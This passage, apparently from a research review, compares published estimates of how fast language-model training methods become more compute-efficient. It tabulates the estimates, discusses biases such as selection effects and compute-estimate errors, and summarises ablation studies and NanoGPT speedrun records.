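Ho and colleagues also compared models trained with about the same compute and found a median capability rise of 0.4 units a year. In their main method, capability rises by 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural log of compute, so a rise of 0.4 units is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.4/0.168), or about 11, each year. They have more confidence in their main result than in these direct comparisons, each of which depends on a handful of models.

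The third study, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, gives a lower rate of 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval of about 2× to 37×. It measures capability by METR's time horizon, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families to find out how much of that growth compute could explain. They found that the time horizon grows roughly in proportion to effective compute raised to the power 0.454.

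A seven-month doubling time means the horizon grows 3.3× a year. With an exponent of 0.454, that growth requires effective compute to increase by 3.3^(1/0.454), or about 14×, a year. If better algorithms contribute 3.5×, training compute has to grow by the remaining 4×. The exponent is the weak point because it comes from only two model families, and the researchers inferred the horizons for one of them, Qwen, from benchmark scores.

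### Gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3

A comparison of two OpenAI models avoids most of this statistical modeling. gpt-oss-20b (2025) used about as much training compute as GPT-3 (2020) but scores far higher on MMLU. Epoch AI converted this difference into a compute-equivalent gain using the relation between pretraining compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models. The gain averages 2× to 5× a year over the time between the two releases.

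Over five years, 2× a year compounds to 32× and 5× a year to about 3,100×, so even in this simple case the total is uncertain by a factor of about a hundred. The comparison probably understates progress in one respect, because OpenAI's larger models also used better methods than its smaller, older ones, and it attributes some of the resulting gains to compute. On the other hand, gpt-oss-20b may have been trained on a larger model's outputs, and MMLU is only one test.

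### Two informed guesses

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that the rate was "maybe ~4x/year". His guess carries some weight because he can see Anthropic's unpublished results, but he gave no method or uncertainty range.

Anson Ho, the lead author of two of the studies above, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. Counting all training compute, including post-training, his best guess was 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and said his guess might change from day to day, but he doubted it was a coincidence that several different methods gave estimates of rapid progress.

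Ho also gave a reason to doubt his figure. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was released in December 2024, almost six years after GPT-2. At 10× a year, its methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two models' designs do not look that different. Ho suspects that much of the gain comes from better training data and from techniques that help only at large scale.

### Evidence since February 2026

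Later experiments have produced lower rates. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with a published recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With a budget of 10^19 FLOP, newer data gave a 12× gain and newer recipes a 3.7× gain. Together these multiply to 44× in six years, or about 1.9× a year.

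In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach found that training efficiency improved about 1.6× a year with the training data and model size held fixed. This estimate excludes gains from better data or a better choice of model size.

These experiments give firmer evidence than a statistical fit because the researchers controlled what changed. But Patel and Han could test only public methods, and their largest runs used less than a ten-thousandth of GPT-3's compute. Their result probably underestimates the gain at the leading companies, whose unpublished methods and much larger training runs may both increase it.

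Most other recent work reuses the older figures. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) takes its pretraining rate from the 2024 preprint. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on whether governments can restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3× to 60×. Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) reports that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by about 13× a year since 2023, but this measures the cost of running models, not training them.

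### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Period | Capability measure | Rate per year | Post-training included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | Loss on three sets of text | 2.8× (90% interval 1.5×–64×) | No |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | Artificial Analysis index | Median 16×; best guess 20× (80% interval 2×–200×) | Gains yes, compute mostly no |
| Ho and colleagues | 2023–2025 | 38 benchmarks combined | 6× (1×–50×) | Gains partly, compute mostly no |
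| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 2019–2025 | METR time horizon | 3.5× (95% interval 2×–37×) | Gains yes, compute mostly no |
| Gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3 (Epoch AI) | 2020–2025 | MMLU | 2×–5× | Gains yes, compute mostly no |
| Amodei | 2025 | Not stated | About 4× | Not stated |
| Anson Ho (Epoch AI) | To February 2026 | Overall judgement | 10× (80% interval 2×–50×) | Yes |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Ten easy benchmarks | 1.9× | No |

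The four large statistical studies, in the first four rows, are compatible with one another, since each interval contains both 3× and 30×. Their central estimates differ partly because they use different methods. Ho and colleagues got results ranging from 2.7× to 20× from the same data, so two papers can differ by that much even if they measured the same thing.

Post-training accounts for some of the rest. Multiplying Anthropic's informal estimate of 3× a year for post-training by the 2.8× a year for pretraining from *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives 8.4× a year, close to Ho's guess. But *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* also includes gains from post-training, and its estimate is only 3.5× a year.

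The most important distinction is between catch-up progress and progress at the frontier. Scher measured catch-up progress, as frontier lines always do. Progress at the frontier is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models for a given amount of compute. It is harder to measure because it depends on something that never happened, such as a developer in 2020 training a model with that year's methods and a 2025 budget.

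Catch-up progress may be faster than frontier progress because followers can use distillation and already know that the goal is achievable. But frontier progress could be faster if extra compute adds little capability there, because a better method would then be equivalent to a large increase in compute.

The first model to reach a level may also have used more compute than it needed. A critic of Scher's analysis argued that its result depended on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers had made up for weaker methods with enormous amounts of compute. The critic wanted separate rates for catching up with such models and with GPT, Claude or Gemini. When Scher repeated the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44×, but the median stayed at 16×. The critic then withdrew the claim that the two models were the main cause of the result.

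The evidence that distillation explains fast catch-up is weak. When Ho and colleagues added distilled models to their data, their main estimate fell slightly, from 6× to 5×, rather than rising. The test is imperfect because developers often do not disclose whether they distilled a model, and some distilled models were probably in the data from the start.

The choice of rate has large practical consequences. Suppose a government regulates models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP because a dangerous capability currently requires that much compute. After two years of catch-up at 3× a year, a developer could reach the same capability with about 10^24 FLOP. At 16× a year, the developer would need about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, and at 60× a year about 3 × 10^21, which is about a hundredth of GPT-3's training compute.

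### Has the pace increased?

The estimates may differ partly because progress sped up, since the higher ones cover later years. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of frontier models rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. However, their test gave a false positive 38% of the time on simulated data with no acceleration.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Training compute has grown by about 5× a year since 2020, so it does not obviously explain the difference. But reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question, and some of the faster rise comes from that rather than from more efficient training.

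Progress in pretraining may have sped up too. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its base models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Converting these figures into a rate of algorithmic progress requires knowing how much compute each model took to train. Using much more compute would also lower the loss, as would training on more code similar to OpenAI's.

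## How uncertain are the estimates, and what could bias them?

Published uncertainty intervals for the rate of algorithmic progress mostly leave out errors that a larger sample of models would not remove. Some of these errors could put the true rate outside the interval.

### Compute and date rise together

Because training budgets have grown nearly every year, a regression can barely separate the effects of compute and better methods. In the hypothetical example below, compute quadruples each year and a capability score rises by 6 points.

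| Year | Compute | Actual score | Prediction if methods improve 2× a year | Prediction if methods improve 16× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 10 + 4 + 2 = 16 | 10 + 2 + 4 = 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 22 | 10 + 8 + 4 = 22 | 10 + 4 + 8 = 22 |
| 3 | 64 | 28 | 10 + 12 + 6 = 28 | 10 + 6 + 12 = 28 |

Rates of algorithmic progress of 2× a year and 16× a year both fit the data perfectly. In each sum, the second number is the contribution of compute and the third is the contribution of better methods. At 2× a year, a doubling of compute and a year of better methods each add 2 points. At 16× a year, a doubling of compute adds 1 point and a year of better methods adds 4, as much as four doublings.

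Only a model whose compute departs from the trend can show which rate of improvement is right. A year-3 model with just 4 units of compute, for example, would score 20 if methods improve 2× a year and 24 if they improve 16×. Real datasets contain such models, but their scores vary for many other reasons, which can easily hide a 4-point difference.

This problem makes estimates unstable but doesn't push them in a consistent direction. The preprint of *Algorithmic progress in language models* repeated its analysis without transformers, which left about half the data. The central estimate of the halving time was still close to nine months, but its 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time would mean that methods got worse.

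### Whitfill's critique

The same study treats efficiency as a function of the date alone, as if all developers had equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that developers differ, and that they choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. The argument is easiest to follow with only the data term of the scaling law. Let ε be the amount by which a developer's data efficiency, in logarithms, exceeds the average for that year. Then

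ln L = ln B − b ln D − m t − b ε

where m is the yearly fall in log loss due to better methods. The rate of algorithmic progress is m/b. The regression has no measure of ε, so if ε is correlated with the amount of data, D, the estimate of b is wrong.

Developers with better methods may also use more data, perhaps because they have better engineers. If so, the regression attributes gains from the better methods to the extra data, which makes its estimate of b too high and its estimate of progress too low. The estimate of progress can also be too high. If Anthropic's methods were good enough to beat xAI with a modest dataset, for example, Anthropic might see no reason to pay for a larger one, which would bias the estimate upward.

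Whitfill simulated both cases with the dataset sizes and dates from the original study, setting the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The regression gave 16.5% when the correlation between ε and the log of D was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much developers are assumed to differ, and Whitfill warns against taking them too seriously. If an estimate of 2.8× a year were biased in the same proportions, the true rate would be about 16× with the positive correlation or 1.6× with the negative one.

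Whitfill also roughly estimated the actual bias. Experiments that hold methods fixed give a b of about 0.37, but the study estimated about 0.04. If selection explains the difference, the study overstated the exponential rate of progress about ninefold. The halving time would then be six years instead of eight months, and the yearly gain would be 1.12× instead of 2.8×.

Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and nine is probably too high. The study left out the floor, E, so its exponent describes the whole loss, while the experimental exponent describes only the part above the floor. For a model with a loss of 2.0 and a floor of 1.7, an exponent of 0.37 on the part above the floor is equivalent to 0.37 × 0.3/2.0, or about 0.06, on the whole loss. Leaving out the floor shrinks m and b in the same proportion, so it has little effect on m/b.

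Whitfill's equations also imply that selection cannot explain the whole gap. The data fix the total yearly fall in loss, so attributing more of it to larger datasets leaves less to attribute to better methods. If b were 0.37, dataset growth of 12% a year would account for the entire fall. Training datasets grew much faster, so methods would have to have become worse. But a much smaller error in b would still matter. If datasets doubled every year, raising b from 0.04 to 0.06 would cut the estimated rate from 2.6× to 1.5× a year.

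Anson Ho, the study's lead author, accepted the objection. Writing for Epoch AI, he said it was "clearly false" that all developers had equally good software, and called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill also found a bug in the study's code, but Ho says it hardly changed the numbers. The wider interval of 1.5× to 64× a year does not allow for the bias Whitfill described, because the researchers recalculated it with updated data for the 2024 published version, before his note appeared.

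Later evidence shows that developers differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They estimate that Microsoft used its compute 60.5 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times as efficiently. Among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Progress shared by all developers increased efficiency by a factor of only 7.5 over the period.

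Developers of larger models appeared to be somewhat less efficient, though the relationship was not statistically significant. If it is real, the usual estimates of progress are too high.

### Which models get counted

The choice of models can affect the estimates as much as the choice of method. Mertens and colleagues' regressions give very different gains for different samples of models. The yearly rates below assume about 20 months between the first and last groups of models.

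| Sample | Models | Shared gain | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 7.5× | 3.5× |
| Major developers | 122 | 2.2× | 1.6× |
| Major developers, models with less compute | 61 | 1.7× | 1.4× |
| Major developers, models with more compute | 61 | 51× | 11× |

The gains in the second and third rows are too uncertain to rule out zero progress. The last row could reflect larger gains at larger scale, but it also depends on a low estimate of how much extra compute helps.

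Frontier lines are even more sensitive to the sample. The compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold among major developers, but nearly 8,000-fold when Mertens and colleagues included small developers. A larger sample is more likely to include an exceptionally efficient model, but also one that was trained for the test or whose compute was underestimated.

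Secrecy about models' compute can make a trend line too steep or too shallow. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher's line for models scoring 45 points starts with Grok 3. OpenAI's o1 had reached that score earlier, plausibly with less compute, but Scher had no good estimate of its compute. Starting from o1 would have made the line less steep. Leaving out a later model can instead hide a real reduction in compute. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who challenged Scher's analysis, expects missing models to make estimates too low on balance.

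Nobody has observed how the language-model methods of 2014 would perform with today's compute budgets, and researchers at the time may also have tuned their models badly. If an old model used twice the compute it needed, any gain measured from it is twice as large as it should be. This error raises the estimated yearly factor by only 8% if the gain is measured over nine years, but doubles the factor if it is measured over one.

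### Errors in compute

Random errors in compute estimates weaken the measured relation between compute and capability. A regression then undervalues extra compute and attributes too much of the improvement to better methods. Suppose the true rate in the invented example is 2× a year, and errors in compute lower the estimated value of a doubling by a fifth, from 2 points to 1.6. Compute then explains 3.2 of the 6 points gained each year. The remaining 2.8 points are equivalent to 1.75 doublings, so the estimated rate is 3.4× a year.

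Scher's results depend heavily on the quality of the compute estimates. The median of the lines is 13× a year with only the most reliable estimates, 16× with the main selection and 70× with every available estimate.

Most datasets also leave out the compute used in post-training. Scher believes that it was less than 10% of pretraining compute for the vast majority of the models, so the error would be trivial. But if a developer used as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, the total would be twice the recorded figure, and the measured gain would be double the true gain. Studies of pretraining loss instead understate overall progress, because they exclude the benefits of post-training as well as its compute. Ho says there is too little public data to estimate a trend for post-training.

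### Short lines and absurd slopes

Converting a short record into a yearly rate magnifies errors. If two models are T years apart, a twofold error in the compute of one of them changes the yearly factor by 2^(1/T). The yearly factor is then off by 15% if the models are five years apart, but by a factor of 4 if they are six months apart.

Scher's line for 45 points covers less than seven months and gives a rate of 30,000× a year. Removing any one model still leaves a rate of more than 3,000×, so a single bad data point can't fully explain the result. The line for 50 points is even less reliable because it rests on two models released five weeks apart. Those two give a rate of 2.1× a year, but adding Grok 4, whose compute is less certain, raises it to more than 10^16×. Scher gave this line no weight in the average.

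Using the median limits the effect of slopes like these, but it cannot correct an error that affects most of the lines.

### What the tests measure

A saturated benchmark hides progress. Contamination (test questions leaking into the training data) and training a model for a particular kind of test both make progress look faster than it is. Shah expects both to affect newer models more.

Ho and colleagues looked for signs that developers had trained models to do well on particular benchmarks. They compared recent benchmarks on which at least one of eight leading developers had reported a score with benchmarks on which none had. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to about twice the compute under their main method. If the gap had built up over two years, removing it would lower their estimate of algorithmic progress from 6× to about 4×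 a year. However, the gap was not statistically significant, and a developer may report a score without having trained for the test.

Scores also depend on how researchers run the tests. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the researchers acknowledge that others may have adopted more favourable settings over time, such as different ways of dividing text into tokens. This would overstate progress, though they think the measured improvements are too large for it to explain. Ho and colleagues combined scores from outside sources that used different prompts and tools, and kept each model's best result. In Scher's index, some older models' scores are estimates of unexplained origin. They have little effect, since starting the analysis in July 2024, which excludes most of them, only changes the median from 16× to 17×.

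### Do the methods really agree?

Ho still thinks that progress of several-fold a year is likely, because different methods and individual cases all support it. But the methods are less independent than they look. Scher, like Ho and colleagues, used Epoch AI's compute estimates, and for many of the same models. Ho and colleagues also used Llama 3.1 models to work out what extra compute is worth, as did the time-horizon study by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* pools halving times of 8.4 months for language models and nine months for image classifiers, but Erdil and Besiroglu worked on the studies behind both figures and fitted similar formulas in each. Whitfill's objection applies to nearly all estimates based on existing models, so they could agree and still be wrong if they share a bias.

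Different methods can give different estimates even on the same dataset. The appendix to *Algorithmic progress in language models* draws frontier lines for models that matched two earlier transformers, Megatron-LM and ALiBi. These lines give halving times of 11.7 and 16.6 months, or progress of 2.0× and 1.7× a year, compared with 2.8× a year for the main estimate.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against very fast progress. It uses about 7,000 model checkpoints from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores that models typically reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six tasks, limits fitted to earlier models also held for later ones, and the share of models they covered was off by less than 2%. The limit for mathematical reasoning, however, kept rising. A few exceptional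 models could exceed such a limit without moving it, so the result does not rule out faster progress among the best models.

Retraining experiments avoid Whitfill's problem because the researchers choose both the method and the compute. Patel and Han's experiments gave 1.9× a year, and Gundlach's gave 1.6×. Independent kinds of evidence therefore agree most closely on a rate of about 2× a year in pretraining. They support 10× a year overall much less consistently, although the experiments were small and left out post-training. Even Shah considers 3× a year too low for catch-up progress, which includes post-training.

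### What would narrow the range

Whitfill recommends experiments that assign compute or methods at random. Researchers could also look for cases where something outside a developer's control, such as a late delivery of chips, changed the developer's compute but not its methods. Ho would like to see ablations at larger scales and a direct measurement of progress in post-training.

An especially useful experiment would be to train old and new recipes at several compute budgets, including an old recipe with far more compute than anyone gave it at the time. This would separate the effect of compute from that of date, and show how much of a measured gain comes from poor tuning of the old model.

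Developers often train a series of small models with the same recipe before a large run. Publishing the compute and scores of one such series a year would show directly how much scores improve with extra compute, without requiring any new training. Developers could also report separate compute totals for pretraining, post-training and the generation of synthetic data. To address contamination and changes in prompting, one organisation could test old and new models in the same way on a set of secret questions.

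## Which innovations produced the gains?

Researchers can measure what one innovation contributes with an ablation, in which they restore the old version of a single component and leave everything else unchanged. If the model then needs 1.44 times as much compute to reach the same loss, the newer component has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.44. Most of the components tested this way have gains of less than 2×. Even together, they give far less than the 22,000× that *Algorithmic progress in language models* extrapolated for 2014 to 2023.

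### One component at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues varied five kinds of component in a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. One was the activation function, a simple non-linear step that lets a network represent more than straight-line relationships. The others were positional encodings, which mark each token's place in the text; normalization of the network's internal signals; the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the learning rate changes during training; and the optimizer. AdamW, the usual optimizer, adapts the step size for each parameter, while the older stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one step size for all of them.

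An old component may need a different learning rate, so the researchers tried at least three for each version. They then compared the compute each version used to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them achieved.

| Component | Older version | Newer version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Positional encoding | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44× |
| Place of normalization | After each layer | Before each layer | 1.87× |
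| Type of normalization | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Inverse square root or linear | Cosine | Under 1.05× |
| Optimizer | SGD | AdamW | 1.67× |

A loss of 5.3 is a perplexity of 200, so these models are much weaker than any in use. They also process only 128 tokens at a time, and the researchers expect the gain from rotary encodings to depend on context length. The optimizer result is open to dispute, because another group found that SGD comes very close to AdamW with the right settings.

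### Why the gains do not multiply

If the separate gains from the newer activation function, positional encoding, normalization and schedule were independent, they would multiply to 3.55×. But when Gundlach and colleagues reverted all of these changes at once, the modern model was only 1.33 times as efficient as the old one. They also compared the modern model with an LSTM, the leading kind of recurrent network before the transformer. The separate gains predict a combined gain of 21.7×, but the measured gain is 7.9×. This comparison adds little independent evidence, because it includes the same changes and its prediction is too high by about the same factor, 2.7.

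The researchers explain this with an analogy to cars. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts do not suit it, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Suppose two innovations halve the compute requirement, but only when used together. Reverting either one loses the whole benefit, so each ablation shows a gain of 2×. Multiplying the two gives 4×, twice the true gain.

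The size of this effect is uncertain. The 1.33× comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes. Measuring the gain from individual training runs instead gives 2.7×, much closer to the predicted 3.55×, and lowers the gain over the LSTM to 5.9×.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, took the opposite approach, adding components to an older design. They trained nanoGPT, a simple open version of GPT-2, for 50,000 steps at two sizes, and recorded how soon each variant reached the baseline's final loss. Three of the components change attention, the step in which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. FlashAttention does the same calculation but moves less data in the chip's memory, multi-query attention stores less information about each token, and sparse attention uses only some of the earlier tokens.

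| Component added | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encodings | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three of the above | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

Here, multiplying the gains in the first three rows gives 3.65× for the smaller model and 1.92× for the larger, within 7% of the combined results. Multiplying separate gains can therefore approximate the combined gain well for some components but not others.

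The runs were short compared with the roughly 600,000 steps the full-size model needs to finish learning. The last two figures for the larger model also conflict with the losses that Sanderson and colleagues report, because both variants ended with a lower loss than the baseline, which by their definition means a gain of at least 1. The table also omits the intended benefits of some techniques. FlashAttention cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320 without reducing the FLOP, and multi-query attention mainly makes a finished model cheaper to run.

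### Mixtures of experts and tokenizers

Some innovations, such as mixture-of-experts, are hard to test in a tiny model. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so it can have many parameters without using them all for each token. From published comparisons, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this reduces training compute by about 2× at most, while Sanderson and colleagues estimate 7× to 11×. The 11× figure comes from comparing the GPU-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which differ in many other ways, and the 7× figure is the training speed-up reported for a single model. The 2× estimate rests on more studies and is safer.

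Gundlach and colleagues cite a gain of 1.68× for tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. The figure comes from a study in which a poor tokenizer raised training costs by 68%. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 blog post, objects that the poor tokenizer was built for English but used on many languages. According to the post, the tokenizer of nanochat, a recent small model, compresses text at most 15% better than GPT-2's did in 2019. The historical gain is probably well below 1.68×, and Gundlach and colleagues leave tokenizers out of their main total.

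Even with generous allowances for both, and 3× for better data, the total is modest:

7.9 × 2 × 1.6 × 3 = 76

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap between 76× and 22,000× to the switch from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and data, two changes whose benefits grow with compute.

### What two leading models used

The ablations cover only a small part of what developers do. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) identifies 36 pretraining innovations in the technical reports on Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, and their predecessors.

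| Category | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading training over many chips | 9 | Pipeline parallelism, tensor parallelism |
| Architecture | 8 | Transformer, SwiGLU, rotary encodings, DeepSeek's mixture of experts |
| Making each step cheaper | 7 | FlashAttention, 8-bit arithmetic |
| Training method | 6 | AdamW, predicting several tokens at once |
| Data and tokenization | 4 | Removing duplicate lines, ending training on high-quality text |
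| Scaling laws | 2 | The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues |

Thirteen of the 36 innovations, including all nine for spreading training over many chips, perform the same mathematics in less time or with less memory. They hardly change the number of FLOP needed to reach a given loss, though without them a developer might be unable to train a very large model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses ablations to test five of the others: the transformer, RMSNorm, SwiGLU, rotary encodings and AdamW.

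Barnett did not estimate how much each innovation helped, so the counts don't show which mattered most. The list also omits innovations that closed developers keep secret, and it counts two ideas twice because DeepSeek published its own work on each. Developers tend to cite their own work, and five of the 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives a dated record of many small improvements to one model. Contestants train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The target is the loss reached by Karpathy's 124-million-parameter copy of the smallest GPT-2, which took 45 minutes to train in May 2024.

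Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), contestants may change almost anything except the stream of training and test text, and they must submit enough runs to show that they did not reach the target by luck. The measured time excludes compiling the program, which in early 2025 took about five minutes for a three-minute run.

These are the seven largest steps, with the later times from Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*:

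| Date | Time before | Time after | Speed-up | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2024 | 45 min | 31.4 min | 1.43× | Tuned learning rate, rotary encodings |
| 4 October 2024 | 31.4 min | 24.9 min | 1.26× | The Muon optimizer |
| 14 October 2024 | 22.3 min | 15.2 min | 1.47× | New activation function, extra normalization, better starting values |
| 6 November 2024 | 10.8 min | 8.2 min | 1.32× | Connections that let signals skip layers |
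| 19 November 2024 | 7.2 min | 5.0 min | 1.43× | FlexAttention, a software tool for faster attention |
| Between March and October 2026 | 67.6 s | 39.9 s | 1.69× | Several at once, including 8-bit arithmetic and fewer layers |
| 28 October 2026 | 39.9 s | 6.7 s | 6.0× | Hints from a table of word sequences |

Between January 2025 and the 67.6-second record, no single entry cut the time by more than about 8%, and most cut it by 1% or 2%. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates of the time saved by 16 of the changes made in 2025. Ten changes to the model or its training saved about 19 seconds in total, and six engineering changes saved 9. None of the 16 saved more than 4 seconds.

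METR (2026) classified the 77 records set up to March 2026. By then the run took 1.43 minutes, 31 times faster than at the start. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a 6.7× speedup, ideas that contestants had substantially adapted contributed 3.0×, and ideas invented for the contest contributed 1.6×. Simple and moderately difficult changes accounted for about 21× of the 31×. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, and developers have since used it in much larger models such as Kimi K2.

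The October 2026 record came from a different kind of improvement. Brunborg used the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The hints lower the loss from between 3.4 and 4.6 to below 0.2 on some test passages that appear only one to five times in those 37 billion tokens, including an extract from *Moby-Dick*, but most of the benefit comes from more common phrases. The gain on this test is sixfold, but looking up repeated text may help much less with reasoning or new questions, so the general gain could be much smaller.

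Because the contest measures clock time, its speed-ups are not compute-equivalent gains. Gundlach estimated the FLOP used for each record and found that they fell roughly in proportion to the time, with other savings contributing little. The early records are consistent with this. By February 2025 the time had fallen 15-fold and the amount of training text nearly 14-fold, from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion. A separate optimizer track counts training steps instead of seconds. For that track, the AI company Prime Intellect reports a baseline of 3,290 steps and a human record of 2,600, a gain of only 1.27×.

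### Did ordinary refinements add only tenfold?

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the core learning algorithm has improved little since 2018. Leaving aside the transformer and the later correction to the balance between model size and data, its author thinks that improvements such as better architectures and optimizers have probably made training less than 10 times as efficient, or about 1.3× a year. The author allows 2× to 3× for mixtures of experts, under 1.5× for five smaller refinements combined and 2× for everything the ablations missed, and the upper ends multiply to 9×. An earlier version of the post put the total at 3× to 5×, but the author raised it after criticism.

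The post discusses other kinds of progress separately. The author accepts that methods for handling long texts are important but does not quantify them. Tuning software to the hardware can save a lot of compute, but only up to a point, because a chip cannot be more than 100% busy. The author suspects that some insiders count this work twice. For example, a company might buy more chips, find that they are busy only 40% of the time instead of 60%, and restore the old figure with better software. Calling that a 1.5× algorithmic gain, on top of the growth in chips, would exaggerate progress.

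The post checks its argument against nanochat, which Karpathy trained for $73 to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, roughly 600 times as much. The post attributes the reduction to cheaper hardware (6×), refinements to the algorithm (5×), tuning (2.5×) and better data (8×). The last three figures are guesses, so although the factors multiply to the right total, the example shows only that the argument could be correct.

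One commenter replied that the ablations had tested six innovations when the field had produced more than 40, and that Muon alone was worth about 2×. A member of Gundlach's team answered that their study covered only up to mid-2023, before many of the innovations on the commenter's list appeared. Another reader doubted, as Anson Ho has, that experiments on such small models could detect the full benefits. The post's author agreed that the underlying estimates probably contain minor inaccuracies.

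The same commenter offered a possible counterexample. Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, reached the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, as Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, two model families from 2023, with about a tenth of the compute. No obvious difference in method explains this. The author pointed out that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books, which may be the reason.

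The speedrun seems a stronger objection, but its contestants tuned everything for one small model and one target. They cut the training text almost 14-fold in nine months without changing its source, though part of the first speed-up came from a better learning rate. When Jordan used the October 2024 program to train a model of 1.5 billion parameters, it matched the larger GPT-2 on HellaSwag for 2.5 times less money than Karpathy's program. At the small size, it was already about 3.5 times as fast. Jordan also expects some of the contest's techniques to fail in larger models. Patel and Han found a 3.7× gain from newer public recipes between 2019 and 2025, which is also below the post's limit of 10×, but they too used small models.

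Part of the disagreement is about what to include. Another commenter argued that post-training should count, since it lets a small model match a larger one that has had only pretraining. The clearest case is training models to reason. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that this improved results on some benchmarks as much as using about 10× more pretraining compute would.

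## Do the gains depend on how much compute is used?

A gain measured in a tiny model applies to a large one only if the old and new methods improve with compute at the same rate. Most of the components in the ablations seem to meet this condition. The exceptions are the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the better balance between model size and data.

Suppose that the reducible loss (the part above the floor, E) falls with compute as P/C^a for the old method and as Q/C^b for the new one. P and Q are constants, and a and b are now exponents for compute. The two methods reach the same loss when

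P/C_old^a = Q/C_new^b

Solving this for C_new and dividing C_old by the result gives

gain = C_old/C_new = (P/Q)^(1/b) × C_old^(1 − a/b)

If a and b are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is greater than a, the gain grows with compute, so no single multiplier describes it. The gain grows faster when measured against the new method's compute, in proportion to C_new^(b/a − 1).

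A method that improves faster with added compute can still do worse than the old one in small models. Sanderson and colleagues call such methods compute-dependent and include the transformer and mixtures of experts among them.

### LSTMs against transformers

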